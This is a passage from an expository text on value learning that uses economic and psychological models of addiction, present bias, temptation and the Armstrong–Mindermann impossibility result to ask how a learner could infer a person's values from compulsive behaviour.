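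Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, replied that the problem was the equation, not the theory. They removed next year's consumption from the equation and tested whether next year's price affected this year's consumption. In simulations, their version detected foresight when they had built it into the data and not otherwise. They then applied it to the same Canadian data.

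| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of next year's price | Standard error of the price effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.772 | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.832 | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.751 | 0.136 | 0.120 |

Only cigarettes passed, and they passed easily. Milk narrowly failed. It met the other two conditions, but its price effect was 1.7 standard errors from zero, just short of the loosest threshold that Dragone and Raggi marked. An effect in either direction counts as foresight in their test, since people may stock up before a price rise, so a slightly more precise estimate could have made milk look like a rational addiction again. Their method is clearly better than the old one, but it still uses next year's actual price in place of the price people expected, and smokers often had no way of knowing the actual price in advance.

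### Taxes that smokers saw coming

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, checked how often smokers could have known about a cigarette tax increase at least a year ahead. Of 160 increases in US state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996, legislators had enacted only 8 that early. When they reran the 1994 study with taxes in place of prices, the effect of next year's tax had the opposite sign from the one predicted. Allowing each state its own trend in smoking also reversed the result.

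They designed a better test using the gap between the day a legislature passes a tax and the day it takes effect. In 68 cases the gap included at least one full month when smokers could know that the price was about to rise but were not yet paying more. Smokers who were looking ahead should have started to cut back then.

Cigarette sales rose after tax increases were passed but before they took effect. California passed a 25-cent increase in November 1988 that took effect in January. Monthly sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December because people were hoarding, then fell to about 6. A value learner with only shop records might have inferred that Californians suddenly liked cigarettes more.

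Gruber and Köszegi measured smoking itself using US birth certificates, which since 1989 had recorded how much the mother smoked and covered about 4 million births a year. Mothers smoked less after a tax had passed but before it took effect. A tax large enough to raise prices by 10 percent was associated with about 1.8 percent less smoking during that period. The effect remained when the researchers allowed for separate state trends. Pregnant women have unusual reasons to cut down, so the effect may not be the same size in other smokers, but its existence is hard to explain if all smokers ignore the future.

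Gruber and Köszegi did not conclude that Becker and Murphy were right. The theory assumes that smokers look ahead, but it also assumes that they are consistent, meaning that when tomorrow comes they will want to do what they now plan for it. Someone with present bias can look ahead without being consistent. Gruber and Köszegi gave such a person the same stock of past consumption, and had her maximize

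U(now) + b × [d × U(next month) + d² × U(the month after) + …]

The factor d represents ordinary discounting, and b represents present bias. Setting b to 1 recovers Becker and Murphy's consistent planner. Suppose that b is 0.9, d is 1, and a cigarette brings 9.5 points of satisfaction at once and 10 points of harm later. A month in advance, a smoker discounts both by a tenth because both are in the future, so she compares 8.55 with 9 and plans not to smoke. When the moment arrives, she discounts only the harm, so she compares 9.5 with 9 and smokes.

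She would still react to a tax that hasn't taken effect. She expects to smoke less once it does, so building up her stock now makes less sense, just as it would for a consistent smoker. The two models differ in how strongly people should respond to price changes at different distances in the future. But Gruber and Köszegi's estimate was only about 2.3 times its standard error when they pooled all the gaps, and splitting it by distance made it too imprecise to use, so they couldn't tell the models apart with their data. This is a small practical example of a problem that computer scientists have proved exists more generally.

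Smokers' predictions about quitting fit present bias better than consistent planning. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 percent had quit by then. Of those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 percent of the ones who predicted they would quit were still smoking, compared with 72 percent of the ones who predicted they wouldn't. Consistent planners may be unlucky, but their predictions should be at least somewhat informative. Gruber and Köszegi also pointed to smokers' demand for ways to restrain themselves.

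The right cigarette tax depends heavily on the choice of model. If smokers are consistent, the government should tax cigarettes only for the harm smoking does to other people, which one widely cited estimate put at about 33 cents a pack, excluding secondhand smoke. If smokers have present bias, the tax should also cover part of the harm they do to themselves. Counting only early death, Gruber and Köszegi put the harm to the smoker at $30.45 a pack, based on an average of 6.1 years lost and standard valuations of a year of life.

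They assumed a b of 0.9 per month, a milder bias than most laboratory estimates. A smoker with that bias overlooks a tenth of the harm, or about $3.05 a pack. The best tax is lower than that, because a smoker who foresees her own weakness already holds back a little. It ranged from $0.33 to $2.89, depending on how quickly the stock fades and how strongly it drives smoking. They ruled out the lowest values because smokers in their data adjusted to new prices too quickly, and settled on a tax at least a dollar a pack higher than the rational theory would justify. The average US cigarette tax at the time was 65 cents.

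The dollar figure depends on an assumed value of b and on a judgment about whose preferences count. Gruber and Köszegi measured smokers' welfare by their long-run preferences. Someone who instead used their preferences at the moment of lighting up would get a different answer from the same birth certificate data.

### Tests since then

In *Rational addiction and time-consistency*, Piccoli and Tiezzi (2021) tested for consistency itself. Smokers unaware of their present bias give the future less weight than consistent planners would, so their smoking this year should be less closely tied to next year's smoking than to last year's, by more than ordinary discounting explains. Using surveys of 4,675 Russian smokers between 2006 and 2018, Piccoli and Tiezzi estimated the tie to next year's smoking at 0.399 and the tie to last year's at 0.407. After they allowed for discounting, the ratio was 0.991,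 where 1 would mean no present bias, and they could not reject consistency (p = 0.991).

This is the best evidence for the consistent planner, but it isn't strong. The test adjusts for discounting using two price effects, each only about twice its standard error, so it could easily miss a moderate bias. The surveys were a year apart, while the struggle over a cigarette may last a few minutes. The test also doesn't cover sophisticated smokers, who know they have present bias.

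Experiments with phones have produced mixed results. In *Leveraging Rational Addiction Theory to Reduce Mobile Usage*, Somasundaram, Zimmermann and Pham (2025) ran three randomized trials in which some people learned in advance that they would later have targets for using their phones less. The first trial, which Somasundaram and colleagues had described in an earlier paper, had 110 students. One group learned that, starting in nine days, they would earn 2 euros for each day they kept their screen time at least 25 percent below their usual level. Compared with students who had no targets, they cut back during the nine unpaid days, and the heaviest users accounted for most of the drop.

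So heavy users can plan around their habits. But people cut back early only when they had a fixed daily target, not when the payment was proportional to the reduction. Becker and Murphy's model on its own seems to predict early cuts in both cases, since both make future phone use more expensive. The researchers' own model also departs from full rationality by including projection bias, people's tendency to assume that their future tastes will resemble their present ones.

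Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, found less foresight. When they temporarily paid people to use social media less, use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that past use builds a habit. But people appeared to ignore this when deciding how much to use. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. If that figure is roughly right, a learner that treated every hour of use as a considered choice would be wrong about nearly a third of them.

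Becker and Murphy's claim that temporary shocks can have lasting effects has also received some support. In *Hysteresis in Addictive Consumption Depends on Time Preferences*, Massin, Nguyen-Van and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of the French population about three addictive goods and found that people's use didn't simply return to its old level after a shock. For tobacco, they found this more in people with present bias. The stock of past consumption may therefore be useful even in models of people who don't plan consistently.

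### Whether any behavior would count against the theory

The social theorist Jon Elster offered a different picture of addiction in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Becker and Murphy group him with writers who describe an addict as several personalities fighting for control. When the nonaddicted personality is in control, it joins Alcoholics Anonymous to weaken the addicted one. On this view, a record of someone's drinking shows which personality was in control each night, and a learner that fits a single reward function to that record is using the wrong model.

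Becker and Murphy replied that a single consistent person can behave in ways that look like a struggle. They gave the example of a binge eater, whose behavior they explained with two stocks. One is her eating habit, which builds and fades quickly and makes her want to eat more. The other is her weight, which changes slowly and makes her want to eat less. As she eats more, the habit grows first and she eats still more. Once her weight has risen enough, she cuts back and the habit fades. She eats little until she has lost enough weight, and then the cycle starts again, with no change in her preferences.

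The explanation is ingenious, but critics are troubled that it fits different patterns so easily. It can account for a steady habit with one stock and a cycle of bingeing and dieting with two. *Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse* describes more recent versions that add random disturbances to the stock, so that even a perfectly rational addict relapses. Røgeberg (2004), in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, called such theories empirically unfalsifiable and their assumptions wildly inaccurate. He objected above all to economists using them to decide what is good for addicts.

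Røgeberg's charge that the theory is unfalsifiable goes too far if it covers the whole theory. It would have counted against the theory if mothers had ignored the taxes their legislatures had passed, or if the Russian smokers had shown clear signs of present bias. But no one has yet found a test that consistent planners pass and all people with present bias fail. His objection about welfare is harder to answer, because a model can predict how much people will smoke next year without showing that smoking is good for them. Røgeberg (2020), in *Addiction Classics*, notes that the theory treats addiction as rational behavior that needs no more attention from government than any other purchase. That conclusion depends on assuming that addicts plan consistently, which is the part of the theory with the weakest evidence.

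Many economists who work on the theory share some of these doubts. Melberg and Røgeberg (2010), in *Rational addiction theory*, surveyed academics who had contributed to the research. Most called the theory a success story that demonstrates the power of economic reasoning, but thought the empirical evidence for it was weak. They disagreed about what evidence would validate the theory and what it implies for policy.

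### What a learner with this model would infer

If a value learner uses Becker and Murphy's theory as its rationality model, the 1.39 points in favor of scrolling in the example of the woman with the phone become a net figure. They equal the value of scrolling to her tonight minus the harm it will do her later. If the learner estimates the later harm at 0.5 points, it must infer that tonight's scrolling is worth 1.89 points more to her than the book. A higher estimate of the harm she knowingly accepts would raise the learner's estimate of what she gets from scrolling.

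If a smoker knows about the $30.45 of harm from each pack of cigarettes and gives it full weight, a learner with this model has to conclude that each pack is worth at least $30.45 more to her than she pays for it. If the learner instead assumes a present bias of 0.9, that minimum falls to about $27.40, and the learner would conclude that a pack she was barely willing to buy leaves her about $3 worse off by her own long-run standards. Neither calculation holds if the smoker has never thought about the harm.

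The learner would also infer that what she wants depends on her history. In the earlier example, smoking improved an evening by 1 point before she had the habit and by 4 points after ten years, because her stock changed while her utility function stayed the same. The learner can estimate the 4-point gap from her choice between smoking and not smoking tonight. But that choice doesn't reveal that her evenings have become worse, falling from 10 to 3 without smoking and from 11 to 7 with it. The learner could therefore correctly conclude that she prefers to smoke without detecting that she is miserable.

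Becker and Murphy accept that addicts are often unhappy and that a death or a divorce may lead people to become addicted, but they hold that such people would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from consuming. An assistant built on their theory would therefore not hide her cigarettes. It might pay for treatment that makes the stock fade faster, since the habit is harmful and a smaller stock would leave her better off. An assistant whose learner did not model the stock might simply buy her cigarettes, which would help her less.

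None of this amounts to inferring hedonism. The utility function has inputs for the addictive good, everything else and the stock, but none for pleasure, and the addictive good can be religion or work as easily as heroin. A hedonist could add that utility is pleasure, so that a smoker whose evenings have gone from 11 to 7 is choosing the least unpleasant option left, but this would not change the number of cigarettes the equations predict.

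## The view that compulsive behavior is an error a learner can model

Smokers who predict they will quit and then don't are hard to describe as following a consistent plan. A learner could instead treat some of their smoking as an error. It would still infer values from behavior, but its model of human rationality would include specific ways people fail to act on their values. A night of scrolling would then be weaker evidence that someone wanted to scroll.

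Most attempts to build such a learner start from the observation that people make plans and then reverse them.

### Plans that reverse

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is d days away is worth only a fraction of its full value:

1 ÷ (1 + kd)

The number k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow. If her k is 1, tomorrow's $110 is worth 110 ÷ 2, or $55, to her now, so she takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth 100 ÷ 31, or $3.23, and the $110 is worth 110 ÷ 32, or $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger payment. On day 30 she faces the original choice again and takes the $100 after all.

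Someone who halved the value of money for each day of delay would also take the $100 today, but she would never reverse a plan, because an extra day halves the value whether it comes tomorrow or next month. Becker and Murphy's consistent smokers discount at a constant rate like this.

A learner also has to account for whether the person foresees her reversals. Suppose a woman is walking to a vegetarian cafe eight steps away, and the route passes a donut store after five steps. Donuts give her 10 points when she eats them and take away 6 one step later. The cafe gives her 2 points at once and 12 one step later. Without discounting, the cafe is worth 14 points and the donuts 4.

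With k = 1, the cafe is worth 1.42 to her at the start and the donuts are worth 0.81, so she sets out for the cafe. At the door of the donut store, the donuts are worth 7 and the cafe, still three steps away, is worth 2.9, so she goes in. She is a naive agent because she assumed at the start that her ranking of the two would not change.

A sophisticated agent with the same tastes knows that she would go in, so the short route is worth only 0.81 to her. A ten-step detour that avoids the store is worth 1.18, and she takes it. Her route looks two steps longer than necessary to someone who knows nothing about temptation.

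### Inferring the weakness along with the preference

Evans and colleagues (their paper dates from 2016) built a learner that doesn't know in advance whether the person it observes has present bias. It has to work out several things at once: what she values, what she believes about the restaurants, whether she is consistent, naive or sophisticated, how large her k is, and how random her choices are. For every combination it calculates how likely her route would be, and updates:

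P(values, beliefs, type, k, noise | route) ∝ P(route | values, beliefs, type, k, noise) × P(values, beliefs, type, k, noise)

When the learner observes her taking the short route and ending up in the donut store, it infers that either her choices are very random or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it. But she can't value it much more, or she would have walked past the store. If the detour to the cafe passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have taken it because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

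In another test, the learner observed the same person three times. She got donuts twice and reached the cafe once, by the detour. A learner whose model leaves out present bias infers that she prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, since someone who preferred donuts would have little reason to take the detour.

That figure favors the cafe only slightly, and it rises if the learner starts by assigning a low probability to very random behavior. Still, the learner did not become confident in the answer that a simple count of her meals would suggest.

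Evans and colleagues also asked people to interpret the routes. In one experiment, 120 people had already seen two walks suggesting that the walker preferred the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation of the donut route, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible explanation of the detour. Another 71 people, who had seen no earlier walks, wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in their answers, as in the model's. One wrote that the walker might just like the second donut shop better. People seem to have inferred temptation most readily when they already knew what the walker wanted, which is what a value learner is supposed to find out.

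Fifty people saw the three episodes together, and 54 percent of their judgments favored the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so the true split could be even. This counts against the idea that people equate the most frequent choice with the most valued one, but it only weakly supports the model's answer. Close agreement would not have proved the model right either, because people may share the same mistaken beliefs about each other. Evans and colleagues said that the field needed a better standard than human judgment.

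The procrastinator in the simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, who left a nine-day task until the last day, makes it easier to see what a learner gains from modeling the bias. In their setup, the work costs Alice 1 point and earns her a later reward R. Suppose that the reward arrives a day after the work, that Alice is naive, and that her choices have no randomness. Then the two options look like this to her:

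- Work today: −1 + R ÷ (1 + k)
- Work tomorrow: −1 ÷ (1 + k) + R ÷ (1 + 2k)

Doing the task tomorrow looks better to her whenever R is less than 1 + 2k, so she puts it off, and the next day she makes the same calculation. On the last day she can't put it off, and she works if R is more than 1 + k. With k = 1, a person who waits eight days and then does the task must value it at between 2 and 3 points.

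A learner that doesn't know k can infer less. Alice might have a k of 0.2 and value the task at 1.3, or a k of 4 and value it at 7. But in every case R is greater than the 1 point she loses by doing the work, so the learner can conclude that she cares about the task. Until the deadline, her behavior is also consistent with not caring, which is why the learner that allowed for discounting stayed unsure.

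### Choices made in a hot state

Discounting models don't explain why addicts sometimes call a choice a mistake while they are making it. In these models, a smoker with present bias does what she most wants at the moment she lights up. She may have hoped that she wouldn't smoke, and she may regret it later, but she doesn't disagree with the choice as she makes it. Bernheim and Rangel (2002) raised this objection in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, citing a heroin user who rushed out to find the drug, knowing as he did so that it was disastrous.

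Two years later, Bernheim and Rangel published a version of their theory in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004). It has three premises: addicts' drug use is often a mistake, past use makes people sensitive to cues that trigger more mistakes, and addicts know this about themselves and try to manage it. At any moment a person is either in a "cold" mode, in which she chooses what she prefers while taking into account that she may lapse later, or in a "hot" mode, in which she uses the drug regardless of what she prefers. Her chance of entering the hot mode depends on her history, the cues she meets and how she lives.

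Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, simulated a user who decides each week whether to go to a party where the drug is present, stay at home or enter rehabilitation. Staying at home halves the chance of unintended use, and rehabilitation removes it. For a drug like heroin, the chance of unintended use rises to as much as 80 percent a week. Simulated users went to parties when they were lightly addicted, and turned to staying home and then to rehabilitation as the addiction deepened. The most heavily addicted mostly gave up trying to avoid the drug. A learner with this model would learn more about a user's values from whether she goes to the party than from whether she uses the drug there.

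The model can be applied to the woman who scrolls on 80 nights out of 100 and reads on the other 20. If seeing her phone puts her in a hot mode on some nights, she scrolls on all of those nights, and the learner should estimate her values from the rest. With β = 1, its estimate depends on the number of hot nights.

| Hot nights | Cold nights spent scrolling | Cold nights spent reading | Inferred value of scrolling minus the book |
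|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 1.39 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.41 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | −0.69 |

The record of her evenings doesn't contain the number in the first column. Bernheim and Rangel agree that they know of no objective way to measure how often people make mistakes from consumption data alone, since someone can always insist that people prefer whatever they choose. They propose adding other data, such as how many people who firmly decide to quit smoking are smoking again within a week. In 2000, 70 percent of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41 percent stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7 percent stayed off cigarettes for more than three months.

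Bernheim and Rangel also rely on evidence from the brain. In a series of experiments, often on monkeys, researchers gave a signal a few seconds before a reward. At first the animals' dopamine system responded to the reward, but after repeated trials it responded to the signal instead, in proportion to the size of the coming reward. They conclude that the system works at least partly as a forecaster, learning from experience how good something will be.

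Addictive drugs trigger dopamine release directly, however good or bad the experience turns out to be. The brain's forecast of pleasure therefore becomes much higher than the pleasure the drug delivers, and cues associated with the drug produce a strong urge to take it. Slower reasoning can overrule the urge but can't correct the forecast. Neuroscientists who separate wanting from liking make a related argument. Bernheim and Rangel argue that these choices should be discarded as evidence of preference because they rest on a faulty forecast, much as a shopper's choice might rest on a false label.

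Their everyday comparison is an American visitor to London who looks left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Visitors do this regularly, so it isn't random noise. Taken literally, revealed preference implies that they like looking left or want to be hurt. Anyone who pulled a visitor back would assume the visitor wanted to cross safely, and would almost certainly be right.

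This theory would stop a learner from concluding that addicts value heroin as much as their behavior suggests, but it would not stop the learner from inferring hedonism. In Bernheim and Rangel's account, both the forecaster and slower reasoning serve to maximize the quality of a person's experiences, and a person in the cold mode adds up "hedonic payoffs". A learner that adopted the whole model would treat addiction as a failed attempt to get pleasure, and would try to help people get pleasure more reliably. It would have assumed hedonism without inferring it from behavior. The two-mode structure doesn't require hedonism, since a person in the cold mode could just as well be pursuing knowledge or her children's welfare.

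Error models can also support opposite policies, even when they both imply that people smoke too much. Gruber and Köszegi concluded from present bias that cigarette taxes should be higher. In Bernheim and Rangel's simulations, the best policy for a cigarette-like product was a subsidy of about 17 percent of its price. In their model, people in the hot mode ignore prices, so a tax does little to prevent mistakes and takes the most money from those unlucky enough to be addicted. Bernheim and Rangel call these results preliminary, and the simulations leave out harm to other people, which might justify a tax. An assistant would have to choose between the two models before deciding whether to make cigarettes more or less expensive.

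### Where the error model comes from

A programmer might let the learner work out a theory of error from data instead of choosing one for it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They used a neural network as the rationality model, which they called a planner, and fitted it jointly with the reward function.

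This doesn't work without further assumptions. Shah told Filan in a podcast interview that the training produced a planner and a reward function that together reproduced the behavior, but that the reward function was basically arbitrary. A machine that pursued it earned about zero true reward on average.

Shah and colleagues tried two ways around this. The first assumed that people are close to optimal, so it started the planner as a perfect optimizer and trained it to fit human behavior. The second gave the learner the true reward function for some tasks, so that it could learn people's biases there and apply them to the rest. Learning the planner could give better estimates of reward than assuming the wrong bias, but the researchers lost much more accuracy by replacing an exact planner with a neural network. They recommended combining learned models with what psychologists already know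 about bias.

The technical loss may shrink as neural networks improve, but neither assumption suits compulsive behavior well. Someone who scrolls on 80 nights when she would rather read is not close to optimal, and a learner that starts from optimality will tend to infer that she wants to scroll. Known rewards are more promising. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximizes expected utility. But the method assumes that a person plans the same way across tasks, and someone who makes sensible choices about lottery tickets may still scroll compulsively.

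A learner that knows a person's bias can sometimes learn more about their values than it could if the person were perfectly rational. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments and found this effect for seven of them, at one or more strengths of the bias. Biased people with different values may make different mistakes in situations where rational people would often all act the same way. If Alice were rational, for example, she would do the task on the first day for any R above 1, so the learner would learn only that R is above 1. As a naive agent with a k of 1, she does it at once if R is above 3, on the last day if R is between 2 and 3, and never if R is below 2.

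In the driving simulation, watching the short-sighted drivers cut the learner's uncertainty from 1.386 to 0.690, about as much as narrowing four candidates to two. Watching the far-sighted drivers barely reduced it, to 1.383.

Those figures assume that the learner knows the bias exactly. Rougher knowledge still helped, even when the learner had the wrong formula for short-sightedness. But Chan and colleagues say that learning more from an irrational person than from a rational one requires a precise model of the irrationality. They used simulated people because nobody can observe a real person's reward function directly. An experimenter would have to infer it, and if she used a mistaken theory of bias, checking the learner against the result would never reveal the mistake.

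Choosing the error model that best predicts behavior doesn't solve the problem either. Milli's (2022) thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, constructs an example with two models of a person. The first assigns the observed behavior four times the probability that the second does, but is worse for inferring what the person wanted. Machine-learning researchers usually keep the model that predicts better, which here would be the first.

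Reversals are also hard to detect in the available data, because this requires observing the same person before and after the reversal. Steinhardt and Evans note that internet services mostly hold short records of many different people. If half of one sample plan in the morning to read and half of another sample scroll in the evening, the data are consistent with everyone following their plans or with everyone reversing them. Companies such as Facebook and Google can follow individuals for years, but the woman's decision to spend an evening with a book might appear in their logs only as a period without activity.

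### Asking about the menu

Milli's thesis also addresses which kinds of evidence would reveal what a tempted person values. It uses a model by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer, in which a person acts twice. She first picks a menu of options, while she is calm, and later picks an option from that menu under temptation. Each option has a value c, which is what it is worth to her without temptation, and a pull t. At the second stage she takes whatever has the highest c + t. At the first stage she values a menu at

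U(menu) = the highest c + t on the menu − the highest t on the menu

Suppose that for the woman with the phone, the book has c = 3 and t = 0, and the phone has c = 1 and t = 4. With both in the room she scrolls, because c + t is 5 for the phone and 3 for the book. In advance, she values an evening with both at 5 − 4 = 1 and an evening with only the book at 3, so she would rather leave the phone at work.

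Her neighbor has the same numbers for the book, but c = 5 and t = 0 for the phone. The neighbor also scrolls whenever she has both the book and the phone, so the two women behave identically once they sit down. But an evening with both is worth 5 to the neighbor, so she would keep the phone.

Milli proved that this holds in general within the model. No matter how many second-stage choices a learner observes, they are equally consistent with a person who ranks the options in the reverse order when free of temptation.

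Choices between menus can show whether the phone tempts the woman. If she prefers having only the book to having both the book and the phone, the phone tempts her, even if she would resist it, because resisting takes effort. With a pull of 1 instead of 4, she would read even with the phone beside her, but the evening would be worth only 2 instead of 3. The method needs a feasible number of questions. Ten activities can be combined into 1,023 menus, but these fall into at most 55 groups of equal value because only the most appealing and the most tempting item on each menu matter. Milli's algorithm sorts the groups by asking the person to compare two menus at a time.

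The answers are useful only if she is sophisticated. A naive woman who expects to read all evening sees no reason to leave the phone at work, and the learner would infer from her answers that it doesn't tempt her. A learner that also had data on her scrolling could at least detect the contradiction.

Later work has begun to apply the same distinction to recommender systems. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) proposes systems that model each item as having an "enrichment" value and a separate temptation, both of which vary from user to user.

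*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) presents a way to infer what users value without modeling every bias. It notes that people may click on an item out of curiosity, reply to it in anger or watch it out of temptation. The method therefore uses one strong signal, such as a user asking not to see an item again, to learn how well each of the other signals indicates value. The paper tests this on Twitter with millions of users. The method needs far fewer assumptions about psychology, but few people press a "don't show me this" button on something that tempts them, so it may miss the cases that matter most here.

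The newest approaches take their error models from language models or test them on language models. Horter and colleagues' 2026 method uses a language model to identify choices that look biased, so its theory of error is what that model has learned from human writing, including a great deal about temptation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* continues earlier work on estimating values and errors together, but it studies the choices of language models. Neither paper shows that its method can recover what a compulsive scroller or smoker values.

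### Whether the modeler has already decided the answer

A skeptic can object that these learners don't discover which choices are errors, because a programmer specifies in advance what counts as one. Evans and colleagues define the walker's preference as her total utility without discounting, so any choice that results from discounting is a mistake by definition. Bernheim and Rangel treat choices made in the hot mode the same way. Milli treats what the person wants before temptation as the target and what she wants during it as interference. A learner can estimate from data how strongly the phone tempts the woman, but a programmer has already decided that the temptation isn't part of what she values.

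Steinhardt and Evans raise a version of this problem with a pilot who reflexively hits back when attacked. The blow may or may not reflect his values, depending on what went on in his mind beforehand, and a learner that sees only his behavior can't find that out. If the learner uses a ready-made classifier to identify actions, it adopts the classifier's criteria, even though philosophers and neuroscientists still debate what counts as an action.

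People who build error models can reply that every learner starts with an assumption about which choices are errors. Boltzmann rationality assumes that rare choices are errors, which is no more neutral than assuming that choices made under temptation are. Chan and colleagues found that assuming Boltzmann rationality could leave a learner worse off than not learning at all. A learner like the one Evans and colleagues built at least considers several theories of the person and uses her behavior to judge which is more likely.

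Some of the assumptions can also be tested. If the walker were simply fond of donuts, she wouldn't take detours around the donut store. A later paper, *A foundation for cue triggered behavior*, sets out conditions that choices and other data must jointly satisfy if its model is correct, so evidence could rule the model out.

The reply answers the charge that error models are arbitrary, but it doesn't fully answer the skeptic. Tests of this kind can show that a person's ranking changes when she reaches the donut store, but not which ranking reflects her values. The London visitor is an easy case because everyone already knows that people want to cross the road alive, while nobody has comparable knowledge about a woman who likes both novels and her phone.

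Bernheim and Rangel warn that if an economist may overrule choices about drugs, someone else may want to overrule choices about books, religion or sex. They point out that psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder until fairly recently, mainly because it departed from a norm, and had no hard evidence that anyone's decision-making had failed. They therefore ask for a high standard of scientific evidence before anyone treats a class of choices as mistakes, and argue that drug addiction meets it because drugs interfere directly with the brain's forecasts.

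By that standard, a learner would have good reason to discount much of what a heroin addict does, but less reason to discount the 80 nights of scrolling. A phone delivers no chemical that triggers dopamine directly, and in 2005 Bernheim and Rangel listed internet use, television and sugar among the things whose addictiveness was still disputed.

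## The view that behavior alone cannot separate error from preference

An error model starts from someone's decision about which choices count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that no learner can work this out from behavior alone, however much it observes.

### Any values fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. Her reward function R gives the value to her of each action in each situation. Her planner p, or rationality model, turns R into behavior, including her errors. Together, R and p produce her policy π, which specifies what she would do in every situation. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner has the exact π from the start. The learner then has to find a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

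Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner (a rule that turns reward functions into policies) produces π from R. The proof is to let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function, so that p(R) = π.

A smoker might light up with her morning coffee, after lunch and whenever a friend offers, and tell her doctor every January that she wants to quit. Her policy includes what she tells her doctor as well as when she smokes. The reward function R could assign value to cigarettes, to healthy lungs or to something unrelated to smoking, and some account of how she makes decisions would still produce exactly this behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

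The possible damage is large. Whatever an assistant does for a person, under at least one of the reward functions that fit her behavior, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

Some ambiguities in IRL are milder than this. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, and watching a person in new environments can often rule out wrong reward functions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine someone's rewards up to a constant. But that proof assumes the learner knows how the person's rewards turn into actions. If the planner is unknown, a new environment only makes π longer, and the rule "output π" still fits.

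### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists have a similar problem, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they usually prefer a simple curve. A value learner could likewise prefer simple pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. They then built three pairs that are barely more complex than the policy:

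- **Indifferent:** the planner outputs π for every reward function, and R is zero everywhere.
- **Greedy:** the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and R is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for everything else.
- **Anti-greedy:** the planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and R is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else.

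The indifferent pair implies that the smoker wants nothing. She smokes mechanically, and nothing that happens to her is good or bad for her. The greedy pair implies that she values each cigarette, each complaint to her doctor and each failed attempt to quit for itself, so her life could not go better. The anti-greedy pair implies that she hates every cigarette and smokes because she always picks the worst option. It also implies that she hates feeding her daughter and stopping at red lights, so an assistant that believed it would try to prevent her from doing any of these things.

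A smoker's policy also fits the two familiar explanations, that she wants pleasure and that she wants to quit but slips. It fits a mirror image of each as well, in which the rewards have the opposite sign and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever those reversed rewards favor.

| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses | What an assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows her policy regardless | Nothing in particular |
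| Greedy | Whatever she does | Always takes the best option | Leave her as she is |
| Anti-greedy | Anything but what she does | Always takes the worst option | Stop her from doing what she does |
| Wants pleasure | Pleasant feelings | Fairly well | Supply cigarettes or a greater pleasure |
| Wants to quit but slips | Being free of cigarettes | Well when calm, badly near a cigarette | Keep cigarettes away |
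| Mirror image of the slip | Staying a smoker | Badly when calm, well near a cigarette | Keep cigarettes within reach |

The interpretation in the last row is more plausible than it looks. Someone might think that the smoker makes her January resolutions because her doctor disapproves of smoking, and that only her smoking reflects her own preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the three degenerate ones. An accurate pair has to describe each human bias in detail. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and their answers change with the order of the questions, so any pair contains information about whoever judged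 it reasonable.

This part of the argument is weaker than the theorem. If the smoker's brain represents her values and acts on them imperfectly, describing both the values and the imperfections could be the shortest way to produce her policy. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because their programs must also contain the policy. The measure also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is a single symbol.

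But the mirror images are a problem even if the reasonable pair is the simplest. Reversing two signs takes very little extra code, so a preference for simplicity can hardly distinguish a woman who wants to quit from one who wants to keep smoking. The Boltzmann formula has the same problem. With β = 1, the 80 nights of scrolling and 20 of reading imply that scrolling is worth 1.39 points more than the book, while β = −1 fits them equally well and implies that it is worth 1.39 points less. Researchers avoid this by requiring β to be positive, which is a sensible assumption but not one they inferred from the record of her evenings.

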